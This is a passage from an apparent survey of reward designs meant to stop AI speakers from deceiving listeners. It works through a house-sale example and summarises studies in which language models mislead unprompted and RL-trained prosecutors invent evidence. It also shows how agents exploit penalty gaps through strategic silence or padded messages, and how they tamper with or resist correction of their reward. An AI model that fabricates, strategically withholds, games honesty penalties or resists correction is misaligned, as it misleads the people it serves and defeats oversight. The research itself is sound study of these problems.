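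Some lies pass tests that many honest mistakes fail. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) uses a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo, tries to protect a comrade by sending his interrogators to a cemetery. By coincidence the comrade is there, and he dies as a result. Pablo's statement is a lie, but it passes the truth, regret and intention tests because the interrogators end up with a true belief and get what they wanted. A strict duty of honesty forbids the lie, the consequences Pablo expected would justify it, and the actual consequences would not.

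A broker who believes a house is defective but calls it "sound" would escape a penalty in the same way if the house turned out to be sound. This matters less if the designer judges the broker's policy over many houses, because most of the houses the broker lies about will turn out to be defective.

### What a designer has to know

To apply the truth test, a designer must know the right answer and measure the listener's belief. It is the easiest test to apply when the designer builds the training scenarios and so knows the facts. The regret test also requires knowing the listener's values and predicting what they would have chosen otherwise. A designer can write these into a simulated house sale, but will rarely know them for someone asking a chatbot about a career or a marriage.

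A designer can apply the intention test without knowing the listener's values, but needs to know what the speaker believes, what the listener believes, and what the speaker would do if the listener's decision were already fixed. Sahbane and colleagues apply the test by checking every possible state of a small game, and warn that the method might become intractable for larger problems. For a language model, the designer would have to estimate beliefs indirectly, as Liang and colleagues did with multiple-choice questions.

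The manipulation test requires judging the means of influence, such as whether a fear is out of proportion to the danger. A person or another model can do this without knowing the outcome, but they need to know how large the danger is. The acceptance test requires predicting how the listener would react to an explanation, and the designer has to decide what the explanation includes. Asking the listener afterwards gives direct evidence, but if the speaker writes the explanation, the speaker has another opportunity to mislead.

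## Penalising influence on beliefs during training

An influence penalty keeps the outcome reward but subtracts an amount for how the speaker changed the listener's beliefs:

reward = outcome reward − λ × influence

The weight λ sets how much influence matters compared with sales, votes or ratings. If it is too small, misleading the listener still increases the agent's total reward. Before setting λ, the designer has to choose what to count as influence. Some measures give a lie and an honest message the same score, so no value of λ can penalise the lie more than the honest message.

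### Penalising the size of the change

The simplest measure is how far the belief moved, in either direction. It has the attraction that the designer doesn't need to know the truth. In the house sale, the word "sound" moves the naive buyer's belief from 0.4 to 0.857, a change of 0.457, whether or not the house is sound. "Defective" moves it by 0.331. If a sale is worth 1 point, the broker earns the same amounts for every house:

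"sound": 1 − 0.457λ

"defective": 0 − 0.331λ

silence: 0

When λ is below about 2.19, the broker calls every house "sound" and the buyer loses 0.2 on average, the same as without a penalty. Above that, the broker stops talking and the buyer gains nothing. No value of λ produces the honest reports that would gain the buyer 0.4, because reporting a defect both loses the sale and incurs a penalty.

A conversation in the 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues shows the same problem. A simulated buyer starts out believing that a house is big and quiet and has a garage, a basement and a backyard. The house has no garage or basement, the seller says so, and the buyer ends up right about all five features. Along the way, the buyer's beliefs change six times in three turns, an average of 2 per turn. Scores for this task usually lie between 0 and 2.5, so a penalty on the size of belief changes would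 give this honest seller one of the largest penalties.

Researchers have mainly used such penalties where there is no truth to compare with, as with people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied programs that choose what to show people online. If training rewards long-term engagement, the program has a reason to shift users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The proposed remedy has three steps:

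1. A neural network learns from records of what users saw and chose, and estimates how their preferences change. This requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.
2. The network simulates how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender before anyone deploys it.
3. The designer compares the simulated preferences with "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designer considers unlikely to be harmful. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is the preferences the user would develop if the recommender picked items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

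The comparison measures how much the user would have valued the chosen items if their preferences had followed the baseline instead. The penalised recommender therefore maximises the sum of the items' values under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones and those they would have under random recommendations.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes, so shifting users toward those tastes increased engagement. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

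| Valued by the user's | One-step planning, no penalty | Long-term planning, no penalty | Long-term planning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, from items that users would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the recommender trained on the network's simulated users instead of the "real" ones. Its sum was then 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way. However, the researchers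 built the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real users' preferences are harder to model.

### Paid to stop people changing their minds

Penalising an agent when people move away from a baseline gives it a reason to keep them there. Carroll and colleagues warn that penalising every departure from initial preferences would make a system try to keep preferences static. They hope to limit this by combining several measures of value. Ward and colleagues object that the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences, and may try to stop the user from developing new interests.

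The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose a house is defective, the buyer's belief that it is sound is 0.6, and a neighbour tells the buyer about the subsidence. If the buyer trusts the neighbour as much as the broker, the belief falls to 0.143. A broker who stays silent loses the sale and is penalised 0.457λ for a change that the neighbour caused. But if the broker insists that the house is sound, the two reports cancel out, the belief returns to 0.6, and the broker earns the full point with no penalty.

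Measuring the change from what the buyer would have believed without the broker removes this incentive but creates others. If talking to the broker prompts the buyer to book a survey, the broker can avoid a penalty for what the buyer would learn from the survey by talking the buyer out of booking one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem called reward lock-in. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what a user initially wants and then trains to satisfy those wishes. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them. The paper compares eight ways to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the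 best policy is to do nothing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that removing an agent's incentive to affect something is different from making the agent keep it constant. For beliefs about facts, a more direct answer to the baseline problem is to measure change relative to the truth.

### Penalising movement away from the truth

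Belief misalignment is the change in distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues calculate it over a list of facts, each of which is either true (1) or false (0):

distance = sum over the facts of |truth − listener's belief|

belief misalignment = (distance after the conversation − distance before it) / n

Here n is the number of messages the speaker sent. The result is positive if the conversation misled the listener and negative if it informed them. Subtracting it from the reward therefore penalises misleading the listener and gives credit for informing them.

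In the house sale there is one fact and one message. If the house is defective, the truth is 0, and the broker earns

"sound": 1 − λ × (0.857 − 0.4) = 1 − 0.457λ

"defective": 0 − λ × (0.069 − 0.4) = 0.331λ

The agent gains by lying only while 0.788λ is below 1, which means a weight λ below about 1.27. It gains from an honest sale at any weight, because a true report of "sound" moves the buyer's belief closer to the truth and earns a reward of 1 + 0.457λ.

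Silence is harder to deter. A hopeful buyer, with a prior of 0.6, will buy a defective house if nobody says anything.

| What the broker says about a defective house | Reward if the prior is 0.4 | Reward if the prior is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 1 − 0.457λ | 1 − 0.331λ |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| "Defective" | 0.331λ | 0.457λ |

With the hopeful buyer, any positive weight λ makes lying score lower than silence, but silence scores higher than the truth until λ reaches about 2.19. At a weight of 1.5, for example, the broker says nothing about the defect to hopeful buyers, who need to know, but tells doubtful buyers. Telling them loses no sales because they weren't going to buy anyway.

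The credit for informing the listener is essential here. If the designer penalised positive misalignment but gave no credit for negative misalignment, the agent would earn more reward by staying silent with hopeful buyers than by telling them the truth, at every weight λ. Lying to doubtful buyers would also remain advantageous until λ reached 2.19, rather than 1.27 with the credit.

Comparing the buyer's final belief with the belief an honest report would have produced, much as Sobel's definition of deception does, would penalise silence but wouldn't change the weight the designer needs. Silence would have a misalignment of 0.457 and the truth would have none. The difference between them is the same as before, so the designer would still need a weight of 2.19. The broker can't affect either baseline, so switching baselines changes every option's score by the same amount and doesn't change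 which option is best.

This penalty is in effect an accuracy reward, because the distance before the conversation is already fixed when the speaker starts, and the speaker can change only the final distance. It shares the weaknesses of accuracy rewards, including the need for an agreed answer. It also uses plain distance instead of a proper scoring rule, so it encourages overconfidence. Squaring the distances would correct this, but it would raise the weight needed to deter lying from 1.27 to 1.37 and the weight needed to deter silence from 2.19 to 2.94.

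Dividing by the number of messages causes a different problem. If the broker sends twenty messages, one of which is the lie, the penalty for the lie is a twentieth as large, and deterring it takes a weight of about 25. An agent trained on this formula could learn to shrink the penalty by sending extra, trivial messages. A designer can prevent this by leaving out the division.

### Does the measure match people's judgments?

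Abdulhai and colleagues tested belief misalignment in conversations between language models on four tasks:

- A seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The facts are whether it is big and quiet and has a garage, a basement and a backyard.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on five possible ways to have more energy, some of which don't work.
- A charity worker asks someone to donate part of a $2 bonus. Some of the facts are unflattering, such as high administrative costs.
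- In a negotiation called Deal or No Deal, two agents divide up books, hats and balls. Each knows only how much the items are worth to itself.

Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations, 15 from each task. The table shows how closely five automatic measures correlated with their ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
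| Size of belief change | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a language model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that a language model says contain false information | 0.609 |
| Language model's rating of deceptiveness from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

Both measures of deception based on the listener's beliefs did better than those based on the speaker's words. In one example, a shopper asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but the agent avoids the question by praising its "responsive panel". The shopper leaves with false beliefs about the screen, the weight and the battery. The agent never says anything clearly false, so the word-based measures detect no deception.

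Belief misalignment's lead over the size of the belief change is small enough to be chance in a sample of 60. The two measures probably agree in most ordinary conversations and disagree when an honest speaker corrects a misinformed listener. This difference matters more in training than in evaluation, because a model penalised for the size of the change would learn to avoid such corrections.

Speakers misled listeners without being told to. Across the four tasks, a language model judged about 26% of their messages deceptive. Further training to follow instructions and behave safely reduced misalignment in some tasks and increased it in others. In the house task, average misalignment was 0.20 for the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and 0.67 for the version with this extra training. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the same training reduced misalignment from 0.44 to 0.13 in the nutrition task. Telling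 the models to be truthful about the house also had mixed results, reducing misalignment for some but raising it from 0.49 to 0.65 for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Training with the belief-misalignment penalty

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B on the house task, using about 9,700 examples and keeping 2,400 for testing. KTO and PPO in the table are training algorithms.

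| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model, before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-trained model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Basic model, imitating a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, aimed at reducing misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The best model's misalignment was 0.11, 77.6% lower than the instruction-trained model's 0.49. Its task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. The model trained only for task reward also ended at 0.40, so some of this loss may come from the training itself rather than from greater honesty. Imitating filtered conversations cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering task reward.

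These results show that a model can learn to leave listeners better informed. They are weaker evidence on whether a penalty can counteract a strong outcome reward. The model with the lowest score was, judging by its label, trained only to reduce deception, and training for task reward alone didn't improve performance on the task. The researchers didn't vary the weight, so the experiment gives no threshold to compare with 1.27 and 2.19. It also covers only one small model and one task.

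The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores in the house task generally ranged from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear between those ends, a conversation that leaves the buyer no better or worse informed scores about 0.67. An average of 0.49 would then mean that buyers usually ended up somewhat closer to the truth. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how much any one of them deceives.

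### False beliefs that escape the measure

An example in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper is meant to show that belief misalignment detects omission. A charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a full team. The conversation scores 0.25. But the donor already believed at the start that the charity had helped 100 children and had a full team, so the worker's silence added nothing to the score. According to the recorded beliefs, the score came from two other changes. The donor wrongly came to believe that administrative costs were high, and stopped believing in the kitchen that the worker kept describing. Both changes look more like errors in reading the donor's beliefs than effects of omission.

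The worker, like the broker who says nothing to a hopeful buyer, leaves a false belief in place. Staying silent has a misalignment of zero, and the speaker loses only the credit for correcting the belief.

The measure also misses beliefs that aren't on the list. A seller may truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms, leading the buyer to conclude wrongly that it has many bedrooms. If the list includes bathrooms but not bedrooms, the seller earns credit for a statement that misled the buyer. The opposite can happen when someone falsely calls a small house big and the buyer guesses correctly that it has many bedrooms. The researchers kept the facts independent of each other to avoid such cases, which they suggest studying in future.

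The score may also miss partial changes in belief. In the example conversations, the listener either believes a fact or doesn't, so a message that weakens a belief without reversing it doesn't affect the score. If a sceptical listener ignores a lie, the liar isn't penalised, even though the same lie would mislead a more trusting listener.

### Penalising particular tactics

A penalty can instead depend on the speaker's methods. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Boyi Wei and colleagues, tests this with criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of the evidence. Over three rounds, it tries to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant is guilty. After each round, the juror reports a probability of guilt. A judge can compare each claim with the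 list, which makes fabrication easier to detect than in an open debate.

The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor's reward was

juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

plus a small bonus for using the right format. Some jurors began at a probability of 0.5, and more stubborn ones began at 0.1. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever evidence the prosecutor did reveal was true. The juror was therefore a naive listener about the facts, however stubborn about the verdict.

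Another language model checked each game for 42 tactics. The researchers classed 31 as acceptable, including logical appeals and storytelling, and 11 as misaligned. Four of the 11 are distortive:

- false information, which here means inventing evidence
- misrepresenting real evidence
- rumours
- false promises

The other seven are coercive. They include threats, misstating the burden of proof, and belief coercion, which means telling the juror what to believe.

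Training on belief change made the prosecutors much more persuasive and much less honest. With stubborn jurors, where the largest possible shift in belief was 0.9, both models ended with an average shift of 0.86. Before training, Qwen3-4B had averaged 0.49 and Qwen3-8B 0.37. Over 100 training steps, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned tactics per game rose by more than 25%. By the end of training, nearly every game against stubborn jurors contained fabrication, compared with 73% of games against neutral ones.

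In one case from before 1914, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The juror's belief reached 0.45 after the first round. The prosecutor had been prompted to be honest about what it presented, but it then produced a confession in one defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and surveillance video did not exist at the time.

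Wei and colleagues examined which tactics the reward favoured by measuring how strongly each was associated with belief change across 8,800 games, after allowing for the strength of the case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the tactics with the strongest associations. Some acceptable tactics, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger changes, but the reward did not favour honest persuasion over other tactics.

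### Instructions, good examples and penalties compared

The first remedy was to list all 42 tactics in the prompt and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training on belief change, this reduced misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then had models imitate 614 games in which the checker found no misaligned tactics. This led to reductions of 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B when the examples came from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, and 19.2% and 27.2% when they came from the model itself.

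These improvements faded once the models trained on belief change. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest, but all of them soon returned to misaligned tactics. In one game, a prosecutor privately listed rules to follow, including one against making false claims. It then presented the juror with a threatening letter that wasn't in the evidence.

The next remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic that appeared in a game. All the models in this experiment also had the list of tactics in their prompts. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

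| Model | Examples before training | Change in misaligned tactics per game | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | From GPT-5.4-mini | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | From GPT-5.4-mini | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalised prosecutors became more persuasive, but by much less than the unpenalised ones, which shifted beliefs by about 75% and 130% more than before. Good examples helped because they gave the model acceptable tactics to build on. A penalty only discourages what the model already does, so a model that rarely tries honest but effective arguments has little to learn from. Perhaps for this reason, adding examples from the model itself did little to improve on the penalty alone.

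Combining instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and the penalty gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty, comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The pattern was similar for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and for the smaller models with a different juror. The penalty also reduced misaligned tactics in two tasks the prosecutors had not trained on, the house and nutrition tasks from Abdulhai and colleagues. All the jurors were simulated, so these figures don't show how persuasive or misleading the prosecutors would be to people.

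### Why coercion fell more than distortion

Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics. Penalised prosecutors largely stopped telling jurors what to believe, but distortion of the facts was harder to remove. Wei and colleagues did not test why, but their other results suggest an explanation.

Coercion is often a matter of phrasing. A prosecutor can delete a sentence telling the juror that the probability of guilt is now above 90% and leave the argument intact. But if the argument depends on an invented confession, a prosecutor who removes it has to find something else that persuades the juror, and the real evidence may contain nothing as strong.

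Coercion is also visible in the words themselves, whereas recognising an invention means checking it against the evidence. The researchers extracted invented claims and asked the prosecutors whether each was true. Judging the same claims, models at later stages of training wrongly accepted more of them than models at earlier stages. Models also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked the question on its own. Some of the inventions were therefore closer to honest mistakes than to lies, and a model that can't recognise a false claim will have trouble learning to avoid it.

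The penalty may add to the difficulty because it depends on whether a tactic appeared in a game, not how often. A prosecutor who invents six pieces of evidence receives a penalty of 0.3, the same as one who invents a single piece. Cutting six inventions to two leaves the penalty unchanged, so training does not reward gradual improvement. Penalising each invented claim separately would fix this.

Even the first invention can increase the agent's reward despite the penalty. Using one more type of misaligned tactic does so whenever it raises the juror's final belief by more than 0.3, and a convincing invented confession could do that. In the house sale, the equivalent penalty would have to be more than 1 point per lie to outweigh a sale, or more than 2 if the judge noticed only half of the lies.

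### Why better detection did not help

The prosecutors often failed to recognise their own inventions, so Wei and colleagues also trained the models to label claims as true or false in the middle of a trial, alongside the training on belief change. Invented claims were typically about 10 words long and real evidence about 33, so a model could have learned to judge by length. To prevent this, the researchers added paraphrases of real evidence and copies with one detail altered.

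The labelling exercise made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The reward for persuasion hadn't changed, and inventing evidence still earned a higher reward. Similarly, more surveys wouldn't stop the broker in the house sale from lying, because the broker already knows which houses are defective and lies to sell them.

Conversely, the penalty reduced misaligned tactics without making the models much better at recognising inventions. A model can learn to stay close to the evidence because it loses points for straying, even if it can't tell which of its claims are false. Better detection might still help alongside a penalty by letting the model work out what it is losing points for, but the researchers didn't report testing the two together.

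### What each penalty leaves unpunished

A penalty on tactics covers only the tactics on its list, and deciding which to list is partly a matter of judgment. Wei and colleagues class time pressure, claims of scarcity, and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable. They also accept priming, which uses small cues that people often don't notice. Philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence, or as pressure short of coercion, would object to some of these.

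The list doesn't include leaving out evidence. In the case of the sailor's bag, one defendant's wife testified that she had carried it into the front room herself. A penalised prosecutor argued the same case for two rounds without inventing a confession or a video, but it never mentioned her testimony, and it raised the juror's belief from 0.1 to 0.82. Some selection is normal for a prosecutor facing a defence lawyer, but these jurors heard only one side.

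The table applies the three penalties to the five broker actions from the discussion of unjustified influence, and to an honest sale for comparison.

| What the broker does | Size of change | Belief misalignment | Misaligned tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfully calls a sound house "sound" | Loses points | Gains points | No effect |
| Lies about a defect | Loses points | Loses points | Loses points |
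| Mentions the survey but not its result | Loses points | Loses points | Probably no effect |
| Says nothing about a defect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Frightens the buyer into a true belief | Loses points | Gains points | No effect, unless it amounts to a threat |
| Repeats an old survey in good faith | Loses points | Loses points | No effect if the survey is in the evidence |

The misleading remark about the survey probably incurs no tactic penalty because the checker's instructions define misrepresentation narrowly. They allow a speaker to draw an aggressive conclusion from a piece of evidence as long as the speaker restates the evidence accurately.

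Some of these gaps close if the designer combines penalties. A broker who loses w points for each lie, as well as λ times the belief misalignment, will stop lying to doubtful buyers once

0.788λ + w > 1

With w at 0.3, a λ of 0.89 is enough, instead of 1.27. This combination still rewards frightening the buyer, so the designer would have to add excessive fear to the list of penalised tactics.

The combination does not lower the λ needed to deter silence. With a hopeful buyer, the broker still does better by not mentioning the defect until λ reaches 2.19, because saying nothing involves no misaligned tactic. If a designer raised the weights only until the lies stopped, the broker would never make a false statement but would still sell defective houses to every buyer who began with a belief of 0.6.

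## Removing the incentive to influence beliefs

A penalty for lying leaves the broker's commission in place, so it works only if it is larger than the commission. A designer can instead calculate the reward so that changing the listener's belief earns the broker nothing. The broker would then have no more reason to lie about a defective house than to tell the truth about it.

Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that don't pass through a chosen part of the world, such as a user's preferences or a listener's beliefs.

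### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it (subtle) and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm (manipulable). A person's political beliefs are one of their examples.

They give several reasons why a designer might be unable to write a suitable reward. There may be no ethical way to rank the possible states, or the designer may not trust anyone to write the ranking down. The agent may be able to alter the mechanism that enforces the reward. The law may forbid the reward. For example, deliberately moving a share price could count as market manipulation. The designer may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

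If a belief is about a plain fact, such as whether a house has subsidence, a designer who knows the answer can reward accuracy. Removing the incentive to influence beliefs is more useful for opinions with no agreed answer and for facts the designer can't check.

### Scoring an action with a different belief put in

An action can affect an outcome by several routes, and causal models can separate them. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) describe a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which changes attendance and therefore test results. To isolate the effect through attendance, they consider how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been online.

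A path-specific objective uses the same kind of mixed scenario, but to leave a route out. For a speaker, the calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as saying nothing.
2. Work out what the listener would have believed after the default action.
3. Work out what would follow from the speaker's real action if the listener held that belief.
4. Reward the speaker for that result.

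In symbols, the score for an action a is

U(a, Z after the default action)

where U is the total reward and Z is the delicate state, here the listener's belief. An ordinary reward would use Z after action a. In the path-specific version, no route leads from the action through the belief to the reward, so by the graphical criterion the speaker has no instrumental control incentive over the belief.

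Over a longer interaction, the designer has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate a policy that the designer trusts. If that is impossible, the designer can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or hold the state at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's real action, even indirectly, because the incentive would then return.

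When an interaction lasts more than one step, experiments alone can't measure these scores. An event caused by the real action may affect both the listener's belief and the rest of the outcome. The calculation has to include that event when working out one of these effects and leave it out when working out the other. This is possible in a simulation but not in a real conversation, where the designer has to rely on further assumptions.

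### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, which is clear but slow, or barge the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
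| Take the long path | Reward of 1, then the game ends | Reward of 1, then the game ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10, then the game ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, earning a total of 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designer calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path. Barging and then taking the short path now scores 0, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

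In this small game, a penalty of 11 for barging would have the same effect, since the ordinary agent would get −1 if it barged. The path-specific objective has this effect without anyone having to decide how bad barging is.

The agent still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that took a random action 10% of the time and so sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, it took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging.

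A speaker trained this way would similarly have no reason to create a false belief, but it might take advantage of one that already existed. If a buyer already believed wrongly that a house was sound, a broker who also handled the paperwork would have a reason to draw up the contract but none to correct the mistake.

### Preferences that drift anyway

A second experiment used Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation. Neural networks recommend topics to ten types of user and earn 1 point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst, which favours networks that make users' tastes more predictable.

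Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as safe to influence, because they thought a service may try to win visitors by being good. They then scored networks for selection as if users' preferences had developed without the network's influence. They tried three estimates of how preferences would have developed: staying at their starting values, changing under random recommendations, and following a simple rule.

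Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy. The version that simulated random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time.

But preferences still drifted, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more, since an accurate network shows people the same topics again and again. A network can therefore change people's tastes substantially just by predicting them well. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition of an instrumental control incentive ignores side effects like this one.

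### When the agent can only talk

In both experiments, the agent could earn reward in ways that didn't involve the delicate state. A broker who can only send messages can't earn a commission that way. The table shows the broker's path-specific reward for each house, with the usual 1 point per sale.

| Default action | Sound house | Defective house |
|---|---|---|
| Silence, with a buyer who starts at 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
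| Silence, with a buyer who starts at 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| An honest report | 1 | 0 |

The table omits the broker's message because it makes no difference. With silence as the default, a doubtful buyer never buys and a hopeful buyer always does, whatever the broker says. With an honest report as the default, the sale depends only on the house. Lying, telling the truth and staying silent all earn the same reward, so the broker learns nothing about what to say.

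Sahbane and colleagues found this problem in the second of their two games. A sender sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to a receiver, who bets on the true number. The sender gets a reward when the receiver bets correctly. But one time in ten, the sender can get a larger reward if the receiver bets on the next number up (or on 0 if the true number is 2).

Without any safeguard, the sender learned to report honestly except on those occasions. The receiver still did best by following the reports, because they were right nine times in ten. Removing the path through the receiver's decision stopped the deception, but the sender also learned nothing, because informing the receiver was its only way to earn reward. A receiver with no information can only guess, and wins one bet in three. Sahbane and colleagues' alternative, which checks policies for deception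 during training and rejects those that fail, produced honest and useful reports in this game.

A path-specific objective that removes the incentive to influence beliefs rules out teaching, persuading and coordinating as well as deceiving. That removes the purpose of a system built to tutor or advise.

A designer can avoid this by adding a reward that doesn't depend on the listener. Suppose the broker earns a bonus of b points for each report that matches the survey. Under the ordinary sales reward, calling a defective house "sound" earns 1 point and telling the truth earns b, so b has to exceed 1 for the truth to earn more. With the path removed, any bonus above zero is enough, because a lie no longer earns anything. The signaller in the war game likewise earned a point directly for the honest action, and the path-specific agent learned to be honest.

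The bonus rewards the message, so the designer has to know the facts but doesn't have to measure what the buyer believes. It doesn't reward clarity, so a technically accurate report that no buyer could understand would earn as much as a clear one.

### Freezing a model of the listener

Everitt and colleagues proposed a similar change for recommender systems. The designer trains a separate model of a user's original preferences, freezes it, and rewards the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective that holds the delicate state at a fixed value.

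The method depends on how the designer builds the model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers the common practice of fitting the model to users' past clicks. Those clicks already reflect how recommendations influenced people. If users had responded to influence differently, the model would have made different predictions and the recommender would have learned a different policy. The recommender therefore still adapts to how people can be influenced, even though the causal diagram for the frozen model shows no path through the user's opinions.

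The house sale shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a designer fits a model to past conversations in which brokers told the truth. Buyers always bought after hearing "sound" and never after hearing "defective", so the model predicts a sale only after "sound". A new broker trained on these predictions will call every house "sound". It gets no reward for changing the beliefs of today's buyers, but it exploits the trust of earlier ones. Meta's advertisement writer was trained with a reward model of this general kind.

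Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty. They wrote that the model must predict what the original user would click on, excluding changes caused by earlier posts, and suggested training it to predict clicks on each post as if that post were offered alone. This removes a post's influence on responses to later posts, but not its influence on the response to that same post, through which a single false message works.

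*Discovering Agents* concludes that a diagram reliably shows an agent's incentives only if the rules for everything except the agent's decisions don't depend on one another. A reward model fitted to human behaviour breaks this condition because the rule for the reward depends on how people respond.

### Judging by what a safe speaker would have led people to want

A frozen model can't learn from the listener, which is a problem if the designer's first guess about what people want is wrong. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses an alternative called a counterfactual reward function. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, then acts to maximise that reward.

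One example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on special squares that change the reward function directly.

An ordinary agent changes the reward function to reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collects both. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have set the reward to favour diamonds if it had followed that policy, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by stepping on the special squares.

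Freezing the reward function instead can make an agent resist correction. In the same grid, an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks if it judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. A conversational agent might similarly try to stop a user from having second thoughts. But if the agent plans as though its reward function will never change, it neither seeks out nor avoids the correction, and it gathers diamonds once it has passed the user.

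To apply the counterfactual idea to the broker, we take reading the survey aloud as the safe policy and judge each sale by what the buyer would have wanted after hearing the survey. The broker then gains 1 point for selling a sound house and loses 1 point for selling a defective one, as with a rating that the buyer gives after moving in. Telling the truth therefore earns more points than lying.

This broker has something to learn, unlike the path-specific one, because its words still affect what the buyer does. As with hindsight ratings, it still has an instrumental control incentive over the belief behind the purchase. It loses only the incentive to change the buyer's standard for judging the result.

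Everitt and colleagues identify two other weaknesses. The agent still has a reason to find out what the user would have wanted, and might do so by unacceptable means, such as a forceful interrogation. It may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. If the user changes their mind for a good reason during the real conversation, the agent could continue to act on the earlier view.

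For a chatbot, the designer would also have to define a safe conversation and predict how each user would respond to it. Reading out a survey is an obvious choice for a house sale, but advice about a marriage has no equivalent.

### Using feedback only to train the next agent

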